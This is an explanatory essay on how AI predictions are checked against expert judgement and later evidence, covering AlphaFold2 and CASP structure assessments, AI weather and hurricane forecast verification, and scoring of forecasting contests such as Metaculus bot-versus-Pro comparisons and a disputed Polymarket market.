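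A new structure, worked out using AlphaFold2's prediction as a guide, fitted the peaks much better, with scores of 0.66 to 0.69. AlphaFold2's GDT_TS against it was about 90. AlphaFold2 had scored lower against the original structure mainly because that structure was wrong, and expert labels can cause the same problem.

The score of 90 isn't an independent result, because the team used AlphaFold2's predictions to revise the structure. They used its model when deciding which doubtful peaks to discard, started the assignment of peaks from its coordinates, and dropped limits on the backbone angles at five residues where its models strongly violated them. These choices could have pulled the revised structure towards the prediction, so the score may be somewhat too high.

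The evidence against the original structure is more independent. The experimenters had made their first list of peaks before AlphaFold2 was involved, and most of the submitted models already fitted that list better than the original structure did. AlphaFold2's models also better fit a second kind of NMR data, residual dipolar couplings, which depend on the directions of chemical bonds. The Q score measures how far a structure departs from these couplings, so lower is better. For one set of backbone bonds, the published structure had a Q score of 0.021 and AlphaFold2's models had 0.013. The experimenters had used the couplings to calculate their structure, while AlphaFold2 had no access to them.

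Some evidence also suggests that the method doesn't simply return the prediction it starts from. Huang and colleagues tried it on another CASP14 target, T1088, a barrel-shaped protein in a bacterial membrane. Starting from AlphaFold2's models, the method did not produce a complete barrel, because the data lacked the peaks that would have fixed two of the strands. For T1029, the team calculated the final structure from a stretched-out chain. The result was close to AlphaFold2's model but not identical, and it fitted the peaks slightly better.

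This evidence makes a good case that the original structure was substantially wrong and that AlphaFold2's prediction was much closer, though how close is less certain. A computer prediction may have contributed to the original mistake. The experimenters had used a model from an older program, CS-Rosetta, to guide their first assignment of peaks, and Huang and colleagues cite this as a reason for care when using predictions to interpret data. They recommend checking any structure obtained this way against several kinds of data, since an error in the prediction can remain in the structure wherever the data don't contradict it.

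Assessors can avoid part of the problem by scoring predictions directly against the experimental data instead of a measured structure. They did this for T1088, whose structure was still unfinished. Eight groups had received a list of possible contacts from the NMR data, and the best of their models had a DP score of 0.55, the same as AlphaFold2's. The best model from a group that had not used the data scored 0.62.

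Such corrections have continued. In CASP16, the assessor for cryo-electron microscopy compared both predicted and measured structures with the experimental maps and suggested possible improvements to three of the measured ones. These cases do not show that predictions are usually better than measurements.

### How predictions fit crystal data

High-resolution crystal data leave less room for interpretation than the NMR data on T1029 did. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared 102 electron density maps with both AlphaFold predictions and the deposited models, the structures that experimenters had placed in the Protein Data Bank.

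Terwilliger and colleagues first had to make sure that the maps didn't favour the experimenters' deposited models. Phases often come from a model, so a map can resemble the model used to produce it. They therefore calculated their maps from the X-ray data and AlphaFold predictions, rebuilding the models in repeated steps without using the deposited ones. They kept only maps whose rebuilt models had a free R value of 0.30 or lower. Any remaining bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

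The researchers measured fit by map correlation, which compares the density that a model would produce with the density in the map. A perfect match has a correlation of 1. The predictions had a mean correlation of 0.56, and the deposited models 0.86. Some of the gap came from predictions that were right in detail but slightly bent overall, or that had two parts of the protein at the wrong angle to each other. When the researchers smoothly deformed each prediction to bring it closer to the deposited model, the mean rose to 0.67, which closed a little over a third of the gap.

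This comparison favours the deposited models, because experimenters had fitted them to these very data and AlphaFold hadn't seen the data. The correlations therefore don't measure skill at blind prediction, but they do show which model better describes the protein in the crystal. For a fairer standard, Terwilliger and colleagues looked at 926 pairs of high-resolution structures in which experimenters had crystallised the same protein in two different ways. Neither structure in a pair was fitted to the other's data.

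| | AlphaFold against deposited model | Two crystal forms of one protein |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference between backbones | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Side chains in clearly different positions | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains clearly incompatible with the data | 7% | 2% |

A measurement of the same protein in a different crystal was typically a better guide than an AlphaFold prediction. Of 733 residues important enough for the original publications to mention by name, 7% had predicted side chains that were incompatible with the data, the same share as overall. The overall share covers only residues that AlphaFold had predicted with at least moderate confidence.

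AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score, and errors were less common where the score was high. But about 10% of residues in the top band, above 90 out of 100, were more than 2 Å from their deposited positions. In one protein, a stretch of the chain predicted with very high confidence lay almost entirely outside the measured density, while the deposited model fit it well.

These results are compatible with AlphaFold2's median GDT_TS of 92.4 in CASP, because a backbone error of 1 Å lowers that score only slightly and a side-chain error doesn't lower it at all. Terwilliger and colleagues point out that an error of about 1 Å has little effect on a comparison of distantly related proteins, which may differ by 2 or 3 Å, but someone designing a drug to fit a small pocket needs to know where the side chains are. The claim that AlphaFold2 matches experiment is reasonable for the overall fold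 of many proteins but mostly false for atomic detail.

### RNA, where human groups did better

Many molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, also fold into definite shapes. CASP began testing predictions of RNA structure in 2022. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* notes that programs based on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind AlphaFold, did worse than human experts in that round. Two years later, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that, on 42 targets, the best deep-learning methods were still no better than traditional ones, which rely on physics and known structures.

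CASP's *RNA Predictions Analysis* ranks groups by adding up their Z-scores. A Z-score is the number of standard deviations a model scores above or below the average submission for a target. The ranking combines three measures of accuracy, including GDT_TS, and counts negative scores as zero. Vfold came first with 26.4 points, ahead of GuangzhouRNA-human and KiharaLab, each with about 23.1. The highest-ranked automatic server, Yang-Server, came fourth with 17.6. AlphaFold3, the successor to AlphaFold2 that also handles RNA, ran without human help and came ninth with 15.7.

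However, "human" in CASP means that people may intervene, and they can still use software. Vfold, the winner, combined a physics-based method with AlphaFold3. Arne Elofsson entered AlphaFold3 twice, once as an automatic server and once as a human group. According to his paper *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (2025), all the predictions in both entries came from the AlphaFold3 web server, with manual changes only for large targets and for ligands, small molecules that bind to larger ones. His human entry finished sixth in the RNA ranking with 16.4 points, against 15.7 for the automatic one. Human intervention seems to have added little here, and the gap is small enough that it might be chance.

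The ranking therefore supports the claim that teams of specialists who could choose and combine programs did better than the programs alone, which is narrower than the claim that experts beat AI at RNA. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* similarly reports that expert intervention can often lead to better models in the contest in general. To find out how much of the improvement comes from the experts' judgement, CASP would need entries from the same team with and without the AI system, or from the same system with and without the team. Elofsson's pair of entries is close to the second comparison.

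A high rank doesn't mean a model is accurate, because Z-scores only compare groups with each other. Almost all submissions were poor when no similar RNA structure was available to copy from. Pairs of bases hold a folded RNA chain together, and groups got most of the standard pairs right but often missed the unusual ones that help fix the overall shape. For one target, the closest model contained none of the six unusual pairs that experimenters had observed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think deep learning did poorly here most likely because the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer structures of RNA than of proteins.

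The same contest produced different results for other molecules. Yang-Server, which runs without human input, was the best single entrant for ordinary proteins, whereas human groups had led for much of CASP's history. AlphaFold3 outperformed every participating group at predicting the positions of drug-like molecules bound to proteins, with a median error of just over 1 Å. But predictions of how tightly those molecules bind were poor, even after CASP had given the groups the measured structures. A good record in one of these categories is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in another.

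### The 2026 round

CASP17's organisers chose problems on which deep learning had done badly, including RNA, very large proteins and complexes of antibodies with their targets. CASP (2026) lists 195 "expert groups" and 74 prediction servers as registered for the round. The conference to discuss the results opened in Rome on 30 November.

Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several first places in an international protein structure prediction competition, including for single proteins, protein complexes and antibody complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects from the structures they produce. They report that it came first among servers on complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA,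 so a human group may have done better.

The supercomputing centre, which was part of the winning team, reported only ranks. A first place shows that EnsembleFold did better than the other entrants, but not how close the models came to the measured structures, or whether antibody complexes are still as hard to predict as they were in 2024, when even the leading group did badly on three of eight.

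General-purpose AI models have also started to make predictions about proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest models matched or beat specialised programs on most of the protein tasks it tried, but were still clearly weak at predicting complete structures. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they were not a blind contest. Some of the designs were also tested in a laboratory, where proteins based on them showed signs of binding to five different targets. This is a different kind of physical test, because it can show whether a protein binds to a target without determining the protein's exact shape.

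## Later events in nature: weather forecasts

Almost anybody can check a weather forecast, but only once the time it covers arrives, as with Goldman's eclipse. Weather forecasts also supply new cases every few hours. Traditional forecasts come from physics-based models, programs that start from the current state of the atmosphere and use equations for motion and heat to calculate what happens next. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather how one state tends to follow another. They now compete with the physics-based models and with human forecasters who consult both.

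### Checking a forecast

Forecasting centres store each forecast when they issue it, so nobody can adjust it afterwards. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) is the American agency that forecasts hurricanes in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Its *Forecast Verification* gives the errors of individual official forecasts back to 1970. If the NHC issues a special update between two regular forecasts, it still scores the original forecast.

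The simplest check on a forecast is a reading from a weather station. The reading doesn't depend on any forecast, but stations are scarce over oceans, deserts and mountains. For global comparisons, researchers therefore use an analysis, an estimate of the whole atmosphere on a grid. A forecasting centre makes an analysis by taking a short forecast from its physics-based model and correcting it towards the latest observations. A reanalysis applies one fixed version of this procedure to decades of past observations. The best known is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, point out that analyses and reanalyses only approximate the true state of the atmosphere, because they rely on a model and on limited measurements.

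Scoring AI weather models against ERA5 may not be an independent test, though researchers often do it, because developers train most of these models on ERA5. If a model has learned to reproduce an error in ERA5, the error counts as a correct forecast, just as it does with expert labels. For example, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared tropical cyclone winds in ERA5 and two AI models with those in ECMWF's operational analysis, which ECMWF makes for its daily forecasts. The winds were too weak in all three, and weakest in ERA5. A forecast that matched the stronger winds in the operational analysis would score worse against ERA5.

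Physics-based models can have a similar advantage. Researchers usually score ECMWF's physics-based model against ECMWF's operational analysis, which the same model helped to produce.

### Squared error rewards hedging

The most common score for a forecast that gives a single number is the root-mean-square error. If xᵢ is the forecast, yᵢ is what happened and there are n forecasts, then:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

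Squaring makes large errors count heavily, which gives forecasters a reason to hedge. Suppose a storm will hit a coast at either kilometre 0 or kilometre 200, with equal chance. A forecaster who names kilometre 100, where the storm will certainly not hit, is sure to be 100 km off, so her expected squared error is 10,000. If she names either of the two possible locations, her squared error is 0 half the time and 40,000 the other half, for an average of 20,000, which is a worse score.

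Under squared error, the best single forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. An AI model trained to minimise squared error learns to produce that mean, which smooths out sharp features such as peak winds. NHC uses average distance for hurricane tracks. That measure doesn't reward hedging in this example, because all three forecasts have an expected error of 100 km.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving probabilities. Centres usually get these from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 15 out of 50 forecasts in the ensemble have rain, the chance of rain is 30%. The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score:

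CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the observed value y did turn out to be z or less, and 0 if it didn't. The score takes the squared gap between the two for every possible z and adds them up, so lower is better. An equivalent formula is easier to calculate:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E means the average. For the storm, a forecast that gives each place a 50% chance misses by 100 km on average. Two draws from it differ by 200 km half the time, so they differ by 100 km on average. Subtracting half of that gives a score of 100 − 50 = 50 wherever the storm goes. A forecast that is certain of kilometre 100 scores 100, and one that is certain of either end scores 100 on average. The honest forecast has the lowest, and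 therefore best, score because the CRPS is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probabilities they believe.

GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in December 2024, was an early AI model that produced an ensemble instead of a single smoothed forecast. DeepMind trained its successor, WeatherNext 2, on the CRPS. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared both with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and a version of GenCast adapted for live forecasting scored 17% lower. But a standard statistical correction that weather services routinely apply lowered the physics-based ensemble's CRPS by 14%, so much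 of the AI models' advantage over the uncorrected ensemble came from errors that weather services can already reduce.

### Hurricane tracks in 2025

Specialists at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) issue an official forecast for each storm every six hours, predicting where the storm's centre will be up to five days ahead. They use their own judgement to combine the output of many models. In 2025 they used AI models in live forecasting for the first time, including one from DeepMind.

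*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for that season. Track error is the distance between the forecast position and the actual one. The table shows mean errors in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km), and each row compares the two sides on the same forecasts.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Number of forecasts | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Number of forecasts |
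|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 193 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 180 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 66 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecast up to 72 hours. Its errors were 15 to 18% lower from 24 to 72 hours, which seems like more than a slight difference. At five days the official forecast was a little better. In the eastern Pacific the two were about equally accurate for the first day and a half, but at four days DeepMind's errors were 27% lower.

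DeepMind has also claimed a larger advance, that its model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. The 2025 Atlantic figures are consistent with this if the earlier model is ECMWF's physics-based one, which had a mean error of 65.2 nautical miles at 48 hours. Compared with the official forecast, DeepMind's advantage at three days was equivalent to less than twelve hours of lead time.

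Some storms are easier to predict than others, so NHC also reports skill, which compares a forecast with a simple baseline. The baseline for tracks uses only the storm's recent motion and the paths of past storms:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline error for 48-hour forecasts in the Atlantic was 191 nautical miles. Relative to that baseline, the official forecast had a skill of 74% and DeepMind's model had a skill of 78%.

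The forecasts provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because two forecasts for the same storm, made six hours apart, will often be wrong in the same way. The Atlantic had only 13 named storms in 2025, and the comparison leaves out the first two because DeepMind's model wasn't yet available. Wallace Hogsett, NHC's science and operations officer, told Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, that results over a whole season matter more than any one storm. Even so, one season in one ocean is a fairly small sample. Counting storms instead of forecasts partly avoids the problem of repeated errors. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* did this for 41 cyclones in 2025 and found that, for about 90% of them, WeatherNext 2 gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did.

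The specialists could often see DeepMind's forecast before they issued the official one, although Cangialosi and colleagues note that forecasts from some AI models did not always arrive on time. Comparing the two forecasts therefore shows whether the specialists improved on the model, not what they can do without AI. For Atlantic tracks one to three days ahead, they would have done better on average by copying DeepMind's forecast.

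Track is only part of what people need to know about a hurricane. On intensity, meaning maximum wind speed, the official forecast and DeepMind's model were about equal in the Atlantic, and the official forecast had lower errors at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. ECMWF's own AI model predicted tracks better than ECMWF's physics-based model but, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), had essentially no skill on intensity. This may be fixable. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, added a simple correction that made the ECMWF model competitive with the best operational intensity forecasts. (An AI system, Claude Fable 5, designed and built the correction in a few hours from one scientist's prompts.)

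### Who draws the best track

The "actual position" in these comparisons comes from the best track, a reconstruction of the storm's path that NHC's own forecasters make after the storm is over. They review the observations and choose a position for every six hours. Cangialosi and colleagues call the result "subjectively smoothed" because the forecasters deliberately leave out brief wobbles. Even when a hurricane has a clear eye and its position at noon is known precisely, the best track may put it five or ten miles away.

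So one side of the comparison produces the ground truth. This could matter at 12 hours in the Atlantic, where the two sides differ by less than one nautical mile. It is less of a worry at 72 hours, where the gap is 15 nautical miles. Any unconscious favouritism would presumably help the official forecast, and DeepMind's model still came out ahead.

There is some evidence that the later reconstruction makes little difference. The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* first scores forecasts against positions that warning centres issue in real time, and reports that switching to best tracks usually changes the season's averages only slightly. However, NHC and similar centres also produce the real-time positions, so this comparison tests the effect of their revisions, not the reliability of the centres. Anyone who doubted a particular best track could draw another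 from the satellite images and aircraft measurements.

NHC also has ties to DeepMind. It helped Google train the model, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Cangialosi, Martinez and former NHC branch chief James Franklin are among DeepMind's co-authors on a 2026 *Nature* paper about cyclone forecasting, cited in *TCBench* (2026). These ties are a reason for outsiders to repeat the comparison. Anyone with the forecasts and best tracks can do so, because measuring the distance between two points requires no judgement.

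### The 2026 season

The figures for 2026 are preliminary because NHC normally publishes its full verification in the spring after a season. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports Franklin's results up to 6 September. Across the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific, DeepMind's model had lower track errors than the official forecast and every other publicly available model. The Atlantic had no hurricane until October, so the Atlantic results cover only weaker storms.

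That first hurricane was Isaias. Physics-based models initially predicted that it would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that it came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. According to KSL, NHC kept its forecast close to DeepMind's from the start, so the experts and the AI model agreed. Their agreement was only weak extra evidence because the two forecasts were not fully independent. Goldman makes the same point about people who follow a guru. As forecasters rely more on the model, the official forecast will become less useful as a measure of human skill.

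Some meteorologists are uneasy about this reliance. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that he doesn't know why the model gets the right answer. He can't learn the reason from its track record, and without an explanation it is hard to know how well the model will do in weather unlike anything in its training data.

### Judging forecasters by disasters

People tend to evaluate forecasts after disasters. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. Three years later a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

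*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains the problem with checking forecasts only after a disaster. Nobody counts the false alarms, so a forecaster who always predicts disaster looks best. A careful forecaster then has to choose between being accurate and looking good.

They show this with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise. An ideal forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts that. An "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5, which is a lot when the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error is 2.12 and the extremist's is 1.61.

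The extremist wins on these cases because the highest outcomes mostly occur when the noise is large and positive, which nobody could have predicted. In this simulation, the ideal forecast for an outcome of 3 was on average 1. For an outcome of 6 it would be 2, so the shortfall grows as the outcome becomes more extreme. Forecasts that look too mild after an extreme event may have been the best anyone could have made.

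The remedy is to fix a threshold t in advance and score every forecast on what it said about values above t. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by starting the integral at t:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ₜ^∞ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

A forecaster who gives a high probability to extreme heat now loses points on every day that stays cool.

### Whether AI models lag on record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI models on weather more extreme than anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and month. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately. Most of the AI models had lower errors over all weather than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, but HRES was better on the records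 at nearly every lead time. The AI models underestimated heat records, and the further a temperature exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

Zhang and colleagues recognise that choosing cases by their outcome risks the forecaster's dilemma, so they added tests that count false alarms. HRES still came out ahead. Wessel and colleagues raise a different objection. The three AI models were trained to minimise squared error, so they forecast the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. On this view, the comparison was between two different kinds of forecast.

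Biegert and colleagues rescored the same three AI models and HRES for 2020 in a way that allows for this. They converted each single-number forecast into probabilities, using the outcomes that followed lower and higher forecasts from the same model, and then applied the threshold-weighted CRPS. The AI models, especially GraphCast and FuXi, did best in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. The ranking was broadly the same whether the forecasts were scored against ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis. But Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same data they scored, so their results show how much useful information the forecasts contain, and the forecasts before conversion still underestimated many records.

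Models that already issue probabilities don't need this conversion. Wessel and colleagues evaluated three-day-ahead forecasts of record heat in 2022 using the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 24%, the live version of GenCast by 21%, and the statistically corrected physics-based ensemble by 14%. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

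This is good evidence that the better AI models no longer lag on record heat, though it covers one year and leaves out wind and rain. It doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain and hedging should matter least. Wessel and colleagues attribute much of the reported weakness to the choice of comparison, but they don't rule out that AI models have trouble extrapolating.

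They also found that the two analyses often differ on whether a record occurred. ERA5 has 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the operational analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. Many of the others are close together in place and time. Even so, the choice of analysis affects which model scores better. Developers had fine-tuned the two live AI models on the operational analysis, and against that analysis they clearly beat the physics-based ensemble. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. In 2020, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 but was the worst of all the models against the operational analysis. These results justify the doubt about training and scoring on the same data, at least for extremes.

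Wessel and colleagues then used readings from 5,778 weather stations. These readings aren't fully independent of the AI models, because both analyses use station data, but the developers had not trained the models on the readings directly. WeatherNext 2 beat the physics-based ensemble on record heat by 10% at 72 hours and by 19% at 84 hours, when it was daytime over most of the world's land. The live version of GenCast beat the ensemble by 7% and 16%. Neither kind of model did especially well at individual stations, where 50 to 52% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles and 62 to 63% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based one.

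## Later events in human affairs: forecasting questions

Forecasters also make predictions about elections, prices, court rulings and wars. A later event can show who was right, but somebody first has to write down what would count as each answer, and somebody has to decide afterwards, using those criteria, which answer came true. Forecasters call that decision the question's resolution. AI systems and skilled human forecasters now compete on such questions in public contests, and it has become hard to tell whether the best AI systems or the best humans are more accurate.

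### From draft to resolution

Many of these contests take place on Metaculus, a website where people and AI programs (bots) assign probabilities to future events. The writer of each question provides background, resolution criteria and fine print, and sets a closing date for forecasts. Metaculus's *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025), a question about one of the site's own contests, opened on 23 June 2025. One of its scores used the forecasts that stood on 28 June. The question closed on 23 August, and Metaculus resolved it on 16 September.

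Some forecasting questions can be resolved by copying a published number. In spring 2026 Metaculus asked for the average American price of regular gasoline in April, and resolved the question as $4.103 using Energy Information Administration figures. Another question that season asked whether a company would count as "a designated supply chain risk" on a certain day, which takes more interpretation to decide. Metaculus annulled 30 of the season's 327 questions, including one that was too ambiguous to resolve clearly.

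A forecasting question depends on a description in words, and what happens may not clearly fit that description. People have to install and maintain a thermometer, but its reading doesn't depend on what anyone means by "hot".

### Whether Zelenskyy wore a suit

On 22 May 2025 Polymarket, a website where people bet cryptocurrency on future events, opened a market on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit by the end of June. Ukraine's president had mostly worn military-style clothes since the Russian invasion of 2022. The market would pay out as "Yes" if anyone photographed or filmed him in a suit by then. Under the rules, "a consensus of credible reporting" would decide whether this had happened, but the rules did not define a suit.

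404 Media reported that Zelenskyy wore a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt to a NATO summit in late June. The *New York Post* called the outfit a suit in a headline, and so did an official Polymarket account, according to Protos's *Polymarket suitgate*.

Polymarket uses a system called UMA to resolve such markets. A user proposes an answer and puts up a deposit, and for a short time other users can dispute the answer by putting up deposits of their own. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital token vote, and each vote is weighted by the number of tokens the voter has staked.

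The first proposal was "Yes", and other users disputed it. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the votes. In the disputes of 25 and 30 June, 93% and 94% of the voting power went to "No Suit Yet", which left the market open. In the dispute of 4 July, after the deadline, 93% went to "No" and 5% to "Yes". The market paid out as "No" on 8 July. Bets totaled $242 million, and The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that more than 57% of that came in the last six days, after the event was over.

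Photographs showed what Zelenskyy was wearing, but people disagreed about whether it counted as a suit. The Defiant reports that UMA had settled the same question in May, deciding that a similar outfit he wore was not a suit. That precedent favoured "No", but the rules named press coverage as the source, and at least some of it favoured "Yes". Token holders settled the dispute by vote.

The vote was not clearly independent either, since a token holder could have a bet on the result. UMA also takes a small part of the stake of those who vote against the majority, which gives voters a reason to predict each other's votes instead of examining the jacket. Tim Craig, of the news site DL News, quotes a defence that the voters have "a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules" for the long-run health of the system. That is a good reason to expect honest votes when the answer is clear, but an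 honest voter could have gone either way on this one. Like the ruling of Hart's scorer, the result was final for paying bets, but critics could still argue that it broke the written rule. Craig lists other disputes from 2025, including a $7 million market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States, which paid out as "Yes" although the countries had no official agreement.

A forecaster who judged the clothes correctly but misjudged how the voters would resolve the question would have lost money. Similarly, in a contest between an AI system and experts, a doubtful resolution can count against whichever side read the criteria differently.

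### Why honest probabilities get the best score

Once a question has an answer, the usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which researchers also used for forecasts of record heat. If p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower score is better. Suppose that the event really has a probability of q. It happens with probability q, giving a score of (1 − p)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − q, giving p². The expected score is therefore:

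q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, q(1 − q), and the first is zero only when p equals q. An honest forecast therefore gets the best expected score, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, like the CRPS for weather forecasts.

If q is 0.7, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for a forecast of 60% and 0.30 for a claim of certainty. Scoring by the plain distance between p and o would instead reward exaggeration, because the expected distance is 0.42 for the honest forecast and only 0.30 for the claim of certainty.

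The term q(1 − q) also explains why Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance, so a forecaster who answers easy questions will have a lower score than an equally good one who answers hard ones.

### How many questions a comparison needs

A single outcome is weak evidence of which of two probabilities was better. Before Colombia's 2026 presidential election, the forecasting company Mantic gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning, against a consensus of roughly 30%, according to its chief executive in CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). He won, so Mantic's Brier score was 0.36 and the consensus scored 0.49 (lower is better). But both forecasts gave him less than an even chance, and Mantic's probability was only a third higher than the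 consensus.

To see how many questions it takes, suppose that one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%, about events that happen 70% of the time. When an event happens, the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.16, so the first leads by 0.07. When it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.36, so the second leads by 0.13. On average the first forecaster leads by:

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

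The two possible differences are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092 per question. That is nine times the average lead. Over n independent questions the standard error of the average is 0.092/√n, and it takes about 340 questions before the expected lead of 0.01 equals two standard errors. More generally, if one forecaster is right about the probability q and the other is off by d, the number needed is:

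n = 16 × q(1 − q) / d²

With 340 questions, the observed lead will still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Exceeding that threshold 80% of the time would take about 680 questions. After 50 questions, the worse forecaster still has a 22% chance of being ahead. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a similar figure from another calculation, in which a forecaster with considerable random error beats a perfect one 24% of the time over 50 questions.

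All this assumes the questions are independent. Questions about oil, gasoline and inflation in the same month partly overlap, as successive forecasts for one hurricane do, so contests provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus regularly compares a team of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros and chooses for their past accuracy and clear explanations. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus gave 173 bots 297 questions that it could score. The Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so lucky answers on the shared questions could not earn a bot a place on the team. The team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

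The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. Each bot had the last hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts to prevent copying. For a question that resolved as "Yes", the bot team's score was:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the question resolves "No", the same formula applies to the probabilities of "No". Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. This is also a proper scoring rule. In the example above, the forecaster who says 60% would score about −2.2 per question on average against the one who says 70%.

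| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which Metaculus published on 1 December. Its interval in the table is a calculation from the reported p-value of 0.935. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two teams were equally good.)

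The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026, since the intervals for those two periods don't come close to overlapping. It is much less clear whether the bots or the Pros are better now. Both 2026 intervals include −2.2, so in either season the Pros could have had an advantage as large as that of the 70% forecaster over the 60% one. The summer interval is also consistent with a sizeable advantage for the bots. Metaculus likewise warns readers not to mistake its spring result for a tie.

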